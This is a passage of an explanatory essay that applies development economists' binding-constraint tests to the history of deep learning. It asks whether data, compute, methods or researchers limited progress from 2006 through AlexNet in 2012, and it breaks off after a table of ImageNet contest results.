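# Which input limited deep learning at each stage, 2006 to 2025

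## What does it mean for an input to bind, and how could one tell?

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains neural networks with many layers, grew from a small academic specialism in about 2006 into the technology behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. This growth required training examples, computing power, workable network designs, and people able to put these together. All of them became more plentiful over the same years, so it is hard to tell which one held the field back at a given moment. Economists face much the same difficulty when they ask why a country stays poor, and some of their definitions and tests apply here.

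### Neural networks and the five inputs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its input might be a photograph, represented as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The first layer consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies the incoming numbers by its own parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer produces an answer, such as the probability that the photograph shows a dog.

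A network's parameters start out random, so its answers are useless at first. During training, a program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the right answer and computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the output was. It then works backwards through the layers to find whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a great many examples. Practitioners then test the network on examples that weren't used in training, because a network with many parameters and few training examples can memorise those examples and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting.

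Labelled data are examples to which people have attached the right answer, such as a photograph marked "dog". Because people must label each example, the cost rises with the number of examples. Unlabelled data, such as untagged photographs or plain text, cost far less. A language model can train on raw text without human annotators, because a program can hide the next word of a passage and use that word as the right answer. Such models read text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average.

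Compute is the arithmetic used for training or experiments, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a given design, the compute in a training run grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples processed. Data and compute are therefore linked, since a team that doubles its data needs about twice the compute to train the same size of network on all of it.

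Methods include the training procedure and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, measures an improvement in methods by the compute it saves. If a new method reaches the old level of performance with a third of the compute, the compute-efficiency gain is three, and multiplying that gain by the compute used gives "effective compute". One of its examples is the switch from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, which processes a whole passage in parallel. Epoch AI also counts better data as an improvement of this kind, since cleaner or better-chosen text reduces the compute needed. Another of its examples, DistilBERT, shows how the inputs overlap. This small language model, trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's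 capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Better data, in the form of BERT's outputs, reduced the compute needed, although BERT had to be trained first.

The last input is researchers. They devise the methods, write the software and decide which experiments get computing time. Their work affects a model only through the other inputs, which is one reason people forget to count it.

### The binding input

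The binding input is the one with the highest marginal return: a little more of it would raise progress most, with the other inputs held fixed. To bind, an input must be not just scarce but scarcer than the inputs that complement it, as *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) argues for workforce skills.

Comparing the effects of "a little more" of each input requires a common unit, and photographs and computer operations don't have one. We can compare equal percentage changes instead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term for this, elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output from a one-percent change in one input while the others stay fixed.

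An invented formula shows how it works. Let C stand for compute and D for data, each in arbitrary units, and let the quality of the resulting model be

Y = 2 / (1/C + 1/D).

This is the harmonic mean of the two, and the smaller number dominates it. Cunningham and colleagues use an expression of the same form for two parts of a training process whose compute requirements add together. Suppose a team has 100 units of compute and one unit of data. Then Y = 2/(0.01 + 1), or about 1.98. Doubling the compute raises Y to 2/(0.005 + 1), or about 1.99, a gain of half a percent. Doubling the data instead raises it to 2/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 3.92, a gain of 98%.

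| Compute (C) | Data (D) | Quality (Y) | Gain from doubling C | Gain from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.82 | 83% | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 18.2 | 5% | 83% |

Data binds in the first case because, with D fixed at 1, Y can never exceed 2, however large C becomes. The elasticities lead to the same conclusion for small changes. In this formula, the elasticity of Y with respect to compute is D/(C + D), here about 0.01, and with respect to data it is C/(C + D), about 0.99.

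With ten units of each, doubling either input adds 33%, so both bind and neither is the only limit. Doubling both adds 100%, more than the separate gains combined, so an observer who varied one at a time would underestimate both. Ties and near-ties seem to be common in practice. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a United States government aid agency, looks for binding constraints in every country it prepares to fund, and its *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* report an average of 3.5 per country.

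All this depends on compute and data being complements, inputs that are each worth little without the other. If they were perfect substitutes, with Y = (C + D)/2, the result in the first case would reverse. Doubling the 100 units of compute would add 99% and doubling the single unit of data 1%, so the shortage of data would hardly matter. In a middle case, Y = √(C × D), doubling either input adds 41% whatever the starting amounts. Calling an input "the bottleneck" therefore also implies that nothing else could substitute for it, though this is often left unstated. If a better method simply multiplies the value of each operation, as the notion of effective compute assumes, then 10% better methods and 10% more compute raise output equally. Elasticities then can't be used to determine which of the two was binding, and the difference between them is how hard each was to obtain.

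Cunningham and colleagues show that a firm which minimises its costs buys inputs until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of output, and that (with constant returns to scale) each input's share of the budget then equals its elasticity. In the first row of the table, 100 units of compute to one of data would be the cheapest mix if a unit of data cost 10,000 times as much as a unit of compute. The team would then be spending 99% of its money on data. Data would still bind in the percentage sense, yet moving money from compute to data would gain the team nothing. An input can be an overlooked bargain only if buyers misjudged its value or could not buy it at the going price. Budget shares are still a useful clue because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, they reflect what firms believe about the returns, even when those beliefs are wrong.

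### Three questions that sound alike

People who argue about bottlenecks in deep learning are often answering different questions.

A laboratory with a finished design and a training run due next month can ask whether more text, more labelled examples or more chips would lower the loss most. This question is about one model, with its design and the methods of the time held fixed.

Cunningham and colleagues model the pace of research separately from the capability of a system. In their model, training compute, data and the efficiency of the algorithms together produce a capable system, while researchers, compute for experiments and, lately, AI systems themselves produce better algorithms. A laboratory might have more text than its current model can use and still advance slowly because its researchers wait weeks for a machine to test promising ideas. It is unsettled how far more compute can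 make up for fewer researchers. Someone who says "we are short of compute" may mean compute for training or compute for experiments.

The input that binds now may not be the one that produced past gains. In the last two rows of the table, a team's compute grows from 1 to 100 while its data stays at 10. Quality rises tenfold, and compute accounts for the whole gain. By the end, however, data binds, and adding compute would barely improve quality. The same growth in compute that raised quality also made compute plentiful. As Rodrik (2013) writes in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, "A constant cannot explain a change." Data stayed constant in this example, so it cannot explain the rise in quality, however badly the team needs more of it now.

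When both inputs grow, the share of the gain credited to each can depend on which is raised first. Suppose compute (C) and data (D) each go from 1 to 10, so that Y also goes from 1 to 10. Raising compute first lifts Y only to 1.82, so data appears to account for the other 91% of the gain. If data is raised first, compute gets the 91%. Published estimates of how much each input contributed to real progress have to divide the gain between them, usually by an assumption about how the inputs combine.

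### Missing, or present and unused

An input can also limit progress when there is plenty of it. Santos and Hani distinguish a country that lacks skilled workers from one that has them in the wrong places, for example because custom restricts women to a few occupations, or because young graduates wait for government jobs while private firms are short of workers. These problems need very different remedies, since training more engineers does not help if the existing ones cannot get to the firms that want them.

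In deep learning, the same distinction separates a collection of labelled photographs that nobody has assembled from a processor that every computer shop sells but nobody has written training software for. A chart of the field would show little use of either, but only the photo collection is missing. The processor goes unused because researchers lack the know-how or doubt that the effort would be worthwhile, so that shortage belongs under methods and researchers.

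An input may also be little used simply because there is little demand for it. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* gives the example of a country with little bank lending. The banks may be short of funds, or bad roads may leave borrowers with nothing worth borrowing for, in which case subsidised credit would not help. On MCC's account, a factor can bind only where supply is low and demand is strong. Researchers in a given year may likewise have used small datasets because the methods of the time were too weak to benefit from large ones.

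Counting inputs can be badly misleading, as the history of schooling shows. Santos and Hani cite figures showing that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. Thailand extended its schooling less than Ghana did and reached Ghana's 2000 level only in 2005, yet Thai incomes boomed while Ghana's stagnated. Something other than years in school was holding Ghana back. Years in school were also a poor measure of what pupils had learned. In six of ten countries in one survey, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided. Counting tokens of text or hours of machine time can mislead in the same way, since a trillion tokens of duplicated web pages may teach a model less than a much smaller, cleaner collection.

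### Four tests borrowed from development economics

The search for binding constraints began as advice to governments with long lists of reforms and little political capital to carry them out. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed ranking reforms by the direct benefit of easing each constraint slightly, rather than by the size of the problem. A country that taxes foreign borrowing very heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if it lacks projects worth investing in. They also noted that easing one constraint can make another worse. For example, cutting the tariff on an imported component can lower a country's welfare if the industry that uses the component is over-protected. Similarly, in deep learning, a much larger network trained on the same few examples may overfit and do worse than the small one.

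*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) turned the idea into a working method, from which MCC takes four tests. No single test is decisive, and MCC calls a constraint binding only when the evidence across them is clear and consistent. Rodrik concedes to critics that one can never be sure of having found the right constraint. He defends the method because it requires anyone who recommends a remedy to say which shortage the remedy assumes and to give evidence of that shortage.

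One sign that an input binds is **a high price**, because people bid up the price of what they lack. Santos and Hani's study of Chiapas, the poorest state in Mexico, suggests that schooling was not what the state needed most, even though its average worker had 2.2 fewer years of it than workers in the rest of the country. If schooled workers had been the main shortage, one would expect employers to pay well for them, but workers in Chiapas earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, sex and ethnic origin. Adjusting for the quality of the schools did not close the gap. In deep learning, the sign would be laboratories paying unusually high sums for chips, labelled examples or particular researchers.

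An input's price does not always show whether it binds. Government-subsidised electricity can be cheap in a city with daily power cuts, so economists have to estimate a "shadow price", which is what users would pay for a little more. Similarly, much of the text used to train language models was free to download, but that does not show that more of it would have been worthless.

**Output responds when the constraint loosens.** In deep learning, this means that performance improves when a team adds more of one input and changes nothing else. This is easier to test than in economics, because a laboratory can train the same network twice, once with double the data, while nobody can rerun Ghana's history with better roads. The result applies only to the methods used, and a later architecture may benefit from data that did not help an earlier one. It also shows the effect on one model, not on the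 pace of research. To measure the effect on research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute, which would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

**People work to get around a binding input.** Firms finance themselves when they cannot borrow, and find their own ways to enforce contracts when they cannot rely on the courts. Rodrik lists both among the indirect signs of a constraint. Deep learning teams likewise put work into doing without a scarce input. For example, a team short of photographs may crop and mirror the ones it has to make extra training examples. This test relies on what people did at the time, which may differ from what they later recall. It tends to flag constraints that were partly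 avoidable, since people put less effort into an obstacle they see no way around.

If an input is binding, tasks that need little of it should advance faster than tasks that need a lot. Economists call this the test of camels and hippos, because a place without water has camels but no hippos. In deep learning, if labelled data is binding, tasks that need many labels, such as reading medical scans, should lag behind tasks that need few, such as board games in which a program can generate its own practice matches. The comparison is reliable only if the tasks are otherwise similar. A board game also has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so quick progress there could equally mean that the field was short of reliable ways to score its results.

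## What held deep networks back from 2006 to 2011?

Researchers had known in principle since the 1980s how to train networks with many layers, but the results had been disappointing. In July 2006 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and his colleague Ruslan Salakhutdinov argued that training worked in practice only with fast enough computers, big enough datasets and good enough initial weights (the parameters on a network's connections). They thought that all three conditions were now met.

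Their explanation was about autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild the image from them. The correct output is the original image, so these "big datasets" needed no labels. Labels might still have been the scarcer input for a network that sorts images into classes. Over the next five years, several groups changed the computer, the data or the starting weights more or less separately, and their results allow a rough ranking of the three.

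### Why the training signal faded

During training, backpropagation works backward through the layers and computes a number called a gradient for each weight. It calculates one layer's gradients by multiplying those of the layer above by the weights in between and by the slope of the function that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. If these factors are mostly small, the product shrinks at every layer. Many early networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than a quarter, so the product of five such slopes is less than a thousandth. This problem, called the vanishing gradient, leaves a deep network with very little information about which way to move its weights.

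The starting weights matter as much as the slopes. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) analysed the common convention of drawing each weight uniformly at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the layer below. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n). At each layer, the backward signal is a sum of n weighted terms, so if all layers have the same width and the slopes are close to one, its variance is multiplied by n × 1/(3n), or one third. Its typical size therefore falls by a factor of about 1.7 per layer, to roughly a sixteenth after five layers.

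Glorot and Bengio found that, with these starting weights, the weight gradients are about equal in every layer at first and drift apart later in training. The gradient on a weight depends on both the error signal coming down from the output and the signal coming up from the input. Each fades as it travels, so the two effects cancel. The claim that only the lowest layers receive small gradients, often given as a summary, is therefore not quite right for these starting weights.

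They also found a more persistent problem with the sigmoid. Early in training, the units in the top hidden layer (the last one before the output) moved to the flat end of the curve, where the slope is close to zero and hardly any signal gets through. A network with four hidden layers began to recover after about 100 epochs, or full passes through the training data, but one with five did not recover in the time they observed it.

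### Training one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, avoided sending a signal through many layers at the start. They used MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network passed the 784 pixels of each image through layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and had about 1.7 million weights. The training went as follows:

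1. The program begins with the lowest layer alone. Each of its 500 units switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on its weighted sum of the pixels.
2. The program runs the same weights in reverse to rebuild an image from the units that are on, then computes the units again from the rebuilt image.
3. For each weight, it compares how often the pixel and the unit are on together with the real image and with the rebuilt one. If the real image gives the higher figure it raises the weight, and otherwise it lowers it. Over many images the rebuilt ones come to look more like the real ones.
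4. It freezes those weights and passes every image through them. The 500 numbers that come out serve as the "images" for the next layer, which it trains in the same way. The top layer also receives the labels.
5. Once every layer has its starting values, the program adjusts all of them together, a stage known as fine-tuning.

In steps 1 to 4, each layer learns from a reconstruction one layer away, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through many layers. When fine-tuning starts, the weights already capture regularities in the images and need only modest changes.

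The first four steps took a few hours per layer on one ordinary processor and left an error of 2.49% on the test digits. Fine-tuning cut this to 1.25%, and the whole run took about a week. On the same version of the task, which doesn't allow methods to use the layout of the pixels, the best plain backpropagation networks had reached 1.51%. The support vector machine, a rival method with only one layer of adjustable weights, had reached 1.4%. The gain over plain backpropagation was 26 digits in 10,000, which does little to show that deep networks could not have been trained without pretraining.

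Hinton and Salakhutdinov's autoencoders gave better evidence that bad starting weights held deep networks back. Without layer-wise pretraining, a very deep autoencoder produced the average of the training images whatever picture it received, even after prolonged training. With pretraining, it rebuilt the pictures almost perfectly. The extra computing time they tried did not make up for bad starting weights. Autoencoders with a single hidden layer could learn without pretraining, but much more slowly, so pretraining did reduce the compute they needed.

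Pretraining also made up for scarce labels. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a label constrains the weights only by the information needed to specify it. Picking one digit out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels supply some 200,000 bits to determine 1.7 million weights. The images contain far more information. In an undated talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton said deep networks had fallen out of favour because there were too few labelled examples and the weights were hard to optimise. He offered pretraining as the remedy for both problems and did not list slow computers as a reason.

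Slow training was already a problem. Other groups had reduced the error rate on MNIST to 0.4% by adding slightly distorted copies of the images to the training data. Hinton and colleagues had not tried this, partly because their fine-tuning was too slow.

### Moving the arithmetic to graphics cards

By 2009, some researchers using pretraining found their computers far too slow. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) listed four recent pretrained networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters. They wanted to train networks with 100 million, which took several weeks on an ordinary processor.

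Raina and colleagues turned to the graphics processor (GPU), a chip that draws images for computer games by doing many simple calculations at once. The card they used had 240 small cores, but moving data between the card and the rest of the computer was slow. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers took about 20 milliseconds, only 0.5% of which was spent on arithmetic. They therefore kept all the weights on the card permanently and sent over the training examples in large batches. Training then ran 12 to 72 times faster than on a dual-core processor, with the biggest gains for the biggest networks. A layer with 45 million parameters processed a million examples in 29 minutes instead of more than a day, and the network with 100 million parameters took about a day to train.

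These timings don't show how much better the larger networks were, but they do suggest that compute limited training on unlabelled images, which were plentiful. Hinton, in *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, described training about 100 million parameters in "a few GPU days" with far fewer than a million labelled examples. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, used 16,000 processor cores for three days to train on 10 million unlabelled images. Pretraining had eased the shortage of labels but required much more compute.

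In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), a group in Lugano, Switzerland, questioned whether pretraining was needed. They suggested that deep networks trained by plain backpropagation might only need more training time than anyone had given them, and asked, "Why is there no literature on this?" They trained five networks on MNIST from random starting weights, using the same model of graphics card as Raina and colleagues. At the start of each epoch, they applied new rotations, stretches and bends to all 60,000 images, so a network rarely trained on the same image twice.

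Their smallest network, with 1.34 million weights, had an error rate of 0.49%, and the largest, with 12.11 million, had 0.35%. The previous record was 0.39%, set by a pretrained network. The difference is four digits in 10,000, which is too small to rank the two methods, but the result shows that large networks could do without pretraining on this task. Beyond a point, depth alone didn't help, as a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each had an error rate of 0.44%.

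Cireşan and colleagues' best training run took 114.5 hours on a graphics card. They measured a 40-fold speedup from the card, so the same run on an ordinary processor would have taken around 190 days. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the Lugano group's networks got below 1% error within two hours. An ordinary processor, at a fortieth of the speed, would have taken a little over three days, less than the week that Hinton and colleagues had spent to reach 1.25%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the Lugano group used distorted images and so relied on the layout of the pixels. Still, it appears that someone with an ordinary processor could have got most of the improvement in 2006, and would have needed a graphics card only for the last few tenths of a percent.

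Graphics cards, too, were available but little used. Until 2007, programmers who wanted to train a network on one had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations. A few groups did so, with modest speedups. Nvidia, which made the cards, released a general programming language for them called CUDA in 2007, and large speedups followed within two years. Deep networks had therefore been held back partly by a lack of software, as well as by limited arithmetic per second.

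### Better starting weights and a simpler unit

Cireşan and colleagues credited their result to computing power rather than clever methods. But their starting weights also happened to be good, so the result did not isolate the effect of computing power.

To keep the signal from fading, Glorot and Bengio drew the random starting weights from a wider range. For a layer with m units and n units in the layer below, the range was −√6/√(n+m) to √6/√(n+m). When the two layers are equally wide, each weight has a variance of 1/n, and the signal's variance stays the same at each layer instead of falling to a third. For layers of 1,000 units, the new range is about ±0.055, against ±0.032 under the old convention. By comparison, Cireşan and colleagues had used ±0.05 throughout.

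Glorot and Bengio tested the new starting weights on computer-drawn images of triangles, parallelograms and ellipses. The network had to name the one or two shapes in each image. With five hidden layers and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function like the sigmoid but running from −1 to 1, the error was 27.15% with the old weights and 15.60% with the new ones. With sigmoid units and the old weights, the error was 82.61%, not much better than the 89% expected from guessing among the nine possible answers. A shortage of labels can't explain these differences, because the program that drew the images could supply unlimited correctly labelled examples. The gains were smaller on real images, where the training sets were small. The error fell from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST, and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

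A year later Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, replaced the S-shaped function with the rectifier, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its slope is exactly one whenever a unit is active, so the function itself no longer weakens the gradient. They compared error rates with and without pretraining on four image tasks:

| Task | Labelled training images | Tanh, plain | Tanh, pretrained | Rectifier, plain | Rectifier, pretrained |
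|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 50,000 | 1.57% | 1.16% | 1.43% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50,000 | 52.62% | 50.79% | 50.86% | 49.96% |
| NORB (toys on cluttered backgrounds) | 233,172 | 19.29% | 17.66% | 16.40% | 16.46% |
| NISTP (distorted characters) | 81.9 million | 36.46% | 35.89% | 32.64% | 32.86% |

Pretraining helped tanh networks on every task. It helped rectifier networks slightly on the two smaller datasets and not at all on the two larger ones, where the rectifier network without pretraining also beat the pretrained tanh network. Nair and Hinton had reported in 2010 that pretraining improved rectifier networks on NORB, reducing error to below 16%. Glorot and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to differences in the models and datasets.

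### Where labels were scarce and where they were plentiful

Pretraining still helped when labels were scarce. Glorot and colleagues repeated the NORB test using only some of the labels but pretraining on all the images. Pretraining helped the rectifier network a great deal when few images had labels, and the advantage shrank to nothing as the labelled share rose to 100%. They also trained a network to predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews, using 10,000 reviews with ratings and 300,000 without. The typical error was 0.746 stars with pretraining and no lower than 0.833 without it. For tasks like this, a shortage of labelled data still limited performance in 2011, whichever unit the network used.

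On CIFAR-10, by contrast, pretraining a rectifier network lowers the error in the table by less than one percentage point. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Ciresan, Meier and colleagues reduced the error to 19.51% on the same labelled images with no pretraining. They used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and trained them by simple backpropagation on graphics cards. The better architecture and the computing power to run it lowered the error by some 30 percentage points, so labels were not yet the main obstacle on photographs of this size.

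Developers of speech recognisers had long worked with large collections of recordings and transcripts. If a lack of labels had been the only thing holding deep networks back in other fields, they should have succeeded in speech years earlier than they did. Success came between 2009 and 2012, when several groups set records on difficult speech tasks using networks with several sigmoid layers, initialised in various ways. By then, training methods had changed and computers were faster.

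Speech recognition then turned out not to need pretraining either. The researcher László Tóth trained networks with four or five layers of rectifier units on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded English sentences. One version misidentified 20.8% of the individual speech sounds, and another misidentified 19.8%. These results matched those of pretrained deep networks and were competitive with the best on TIMIT. Switching to rectifier units required only small changes to existing software.

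The comparison between speech and photographs does not isolate the effect of label supply. A snippet of sound is a much smaller input than a photograph, so the speech networks could also get by with less compute.

### A 1989 network with 2022 methods

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, used modern hardware and knowledge to revisit a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The convolutional network had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. Training took three days on LeCun's workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images no longer existed, so Karpathy substituted MNIST digits shrunk to the same size.

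LeCun's network misclassified 5.0% of its test digits, and Karpathy's copy misclassified 4.09%, or 82 of 2,007. Karpathy then added later methods in stages, keeping the same 7,291 training images and the same network size. With a modern loss function, the network fit its training images perfectly but did slightly worse on new ones, making 87 errors. A newer rule for updating the weights reduced the errors to 72. Randomly shifting the training images by a pixel and making more passes through the data reduced them to 43. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting, along with rectifiers and still more passes, left 32 errors, or 1.59%. Rectifiers alone made no substantial difference, as expected in such a shallow network, where the gradient passes through few layers. Together, the changes removed about 60% of the errors and nearly quadrupled the training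 time.

More data also helped, but less. With the 1989 methods and 50,000 images instead of 7,291, the network made 54 errors, a third fewer than before. Karpathy trained this version for 100 passes, so it processed about 30 times as many examples as the original. That would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation, though fewer passes might have been enough. More data and new methods together reduced the errors to 24. Karpathy concluded that someone who travelled back to 1989 would soon have run out of improvements without a bigger computer.

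Know-how improved this network more than a sevenfold increase in labelled data did, and it took much less computing time. However, the largest single improvement came from shifting the images, which creates extra training examples. Shifting counts as a method, but it worked because the network was short of data.

### Was pretraining a substitute for compute?

Hinton later put most of the blame on slow computers. In a 2012 online lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, he said that most machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s because computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and the initial weights were not sensible. Slides from a University of Waterloo course quote another version of his list, in which labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, computers were millions of times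 too slow, the initial weights were set "in a stupid way", and the non-linearity was the wrong type, meaning the S-shaped functions. The two estimates for computers differ by a factor of about a thousand, so the figures are best read as a ranking, with slow computers above small datasets.

Both lists also describe an earlier period. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that the computing power one euro could buy had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At the lower rate, it would have grown about 2,500-fold between 1989 and 2006. That would nearly have made up a shortfall of "thousands", at least for problems as small as handwritten digits, but not one of "millions".

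The experiments suggest that method was the first limit on deep networks from 2006 to 2011. With bad starting weights and sigmoid units, extra computing time could be almost useless, as it was for the stuck five-layer networks and the autoencoder trained without pretraining. Better starting weights and rectifiers produced large gains on the same machines with the same data. Pretraining mostly compensated for not knowing these methods and for the shortage of labels. It was a poor substitute for compute in fully deep networks because it used a lot of compute itself. Once researchers could start a network properly, computing power became the next limit almost immediately, and the larger networks in Lugano and the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 both benefited from more of it.

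This ranking is fairly secure for small images but much less so for larger ones. The experiments used digits and thumbnail photographs, and did not test how deep networks would perform on large photographs in a thousand categories. A team from Hinton's laboratory took on that problem in 2012 with AlexNet. Machine learning researchers could have adopted the rectifier much earlier, since it needs no special hardware and brain modellers were using it in the 1990s, but few of them were still looking for ways to make deep networks work.

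## Was labelled data the missing input in 2012?

In October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky presented a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, that had won the year's main image recognition contest by a wide margin. He and Ilya Sutskever, both graduate students of Hinton's in Toronto, had trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The contest had supplied about as many photographs in 2010 and 2011, and nobody had done nearly so well with them, which is evidence against labelled data being the missing input. It is still the obvious candidate, because earlier deep networks had mostly learned from digits and thumbnails, and before 2009 nobody had published a checked collection of photographs anywhere near this size.

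### Building ImageNet

The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li began planning when she became a professor at Princeton in January 2007. Earlier, at Caltech, she had assembled Caltech 101, which had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had noticed that recognition programs tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on Li's memoir, adds that she was preoccupied with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. She wanted a collection that covered all of them. In the slides *Where have we been?* (2017), Li and her former student Jia Deng described the aim as moving the field's attention from modelling to "Lots of data."

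The categories came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and places specific terms under general ones, so "German shepherd" comes under "dog". Li dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 kinds of object. Her team then collected candidate photographs from image search engines. Each search returned at most about a thousand images, so the team added longer queries, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

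Photographs were plentiful, but people to check them were scarce. Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates. According to Li and Deng's slides, checking 10,000 candidate images for each of 40,000 categories, three times each at two images per second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years. The team also considered letting a program do part of the work, but decided against it because a machine-labelled dataset could be no better than the best algorithms of the time.

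Li then heard about Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website launched a couple of years earlier where people do small tasks for pay. Workers read the definition of a category and marked the candidate images that showed it. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) described how the team handled mistakes in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. A label of "Burmese cat" might need five people to agree before it was reliable, and "cat" far fewer. The team therefore had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category, and used the results to decide how many votes the remaining images needed. A later check found 99.7% of the labels correct. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the labelling, which took about two years.

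*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) announced a target of 500 to 1,000 images for most of WordNet's 80,000 noun categories. The collection never covered that many categories, but by August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. PASCAL VOC, the field's standard competition dataset, had 19,737 images in 20 categories in 2010.

There was little demand for ImageNet in its first three years. Many of Li's colleagues had doubted that the algorithms of the time could benefit from so many images, and a mentor told her in 2007, "I think you've taken this idea way too far." The 2009 conference accepted ImageNet as a poster rather than a talk. To attract interest, Li's group started an annual contest in 2010 using 1,000 of the categories. Eleven teams entered in the first year and four in the second, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

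### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet had eight layers with adjustable weights. The first five were convolutional, and the other three were fully connected, meaning each unit took input from every unit in the layer below. The last layer gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The design was close to that of a seven-layer network Yann LeCun had published in 1998 for reading documents, but AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in LeCun's network. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained it for five to six days on two consumer graphics cards, Nvidia GTX 580s.

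For a network this large, even 1.2 million labels were few. Choosing one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the labels supplied some 12 million bits to determine 60 million parameters. That is a fifth of a bit per parameter, not much more than the eighth of a bit or so that Hinton's group had for handwritten digits in 2006. The Toronto team took two main steps against overfitting:

- **Extra views.** The program cut random squares of 224 by 224 pixels out of photographs of 256 by 256, and mirrored some of them. As Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* calculates, this gives up to 2,048 views of each photograph, although they overlap heavily.
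- **Dropout.** Each time the network saw an image, the program switched off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers, so that no unit could rely on particular others being present.

Both steps compensated for having too few labels. The team also put half of the network on each of two graphics cards, because the whole network did not fit into the memory of one. These workarounds suggest that both labels and computing hardware limited AlexNet.

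Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that their network's size was limited mainly by the memory of the graphics cards of the time and by how long they were willing to train. They also expected faster cards and bigger datasets to improve the results without any other change. But they were describing what limited the size of one network, and a larger network might well have done worse without the steps they took against overfitting.

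Removing any one of the network's five convolutional layers made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1% of the parameters. Depth therefore contributed something that the parameter count doesn't measure.

Dropout mattered even more. In July 2012, three months before the Florence conference, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, reported on an earlier network trained with a single GTX 580 on the 2010 contest images. They measured top-1 error, the share of test images for which the program's first guess is wrong. The best method without a neural network had an error of 45.7%. Their network had 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it. The version without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly without it. With the same images and the same card,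 dropout made the difference between losing to the older methods and beating them, though training took more computing and lasted four days instead of two.

### The same photographs without a deep network

The contest ranked teams by top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct category is not among the program's five guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues list the results of every team:

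| Year | Training images | Best result without a deep network | Best deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,261,406 | 28.2% | none entered |
| 2011 | 1,229,413 | 25.8% | none entered |
| 2012 | 1,281,167 | 26.2% | 16.4% |

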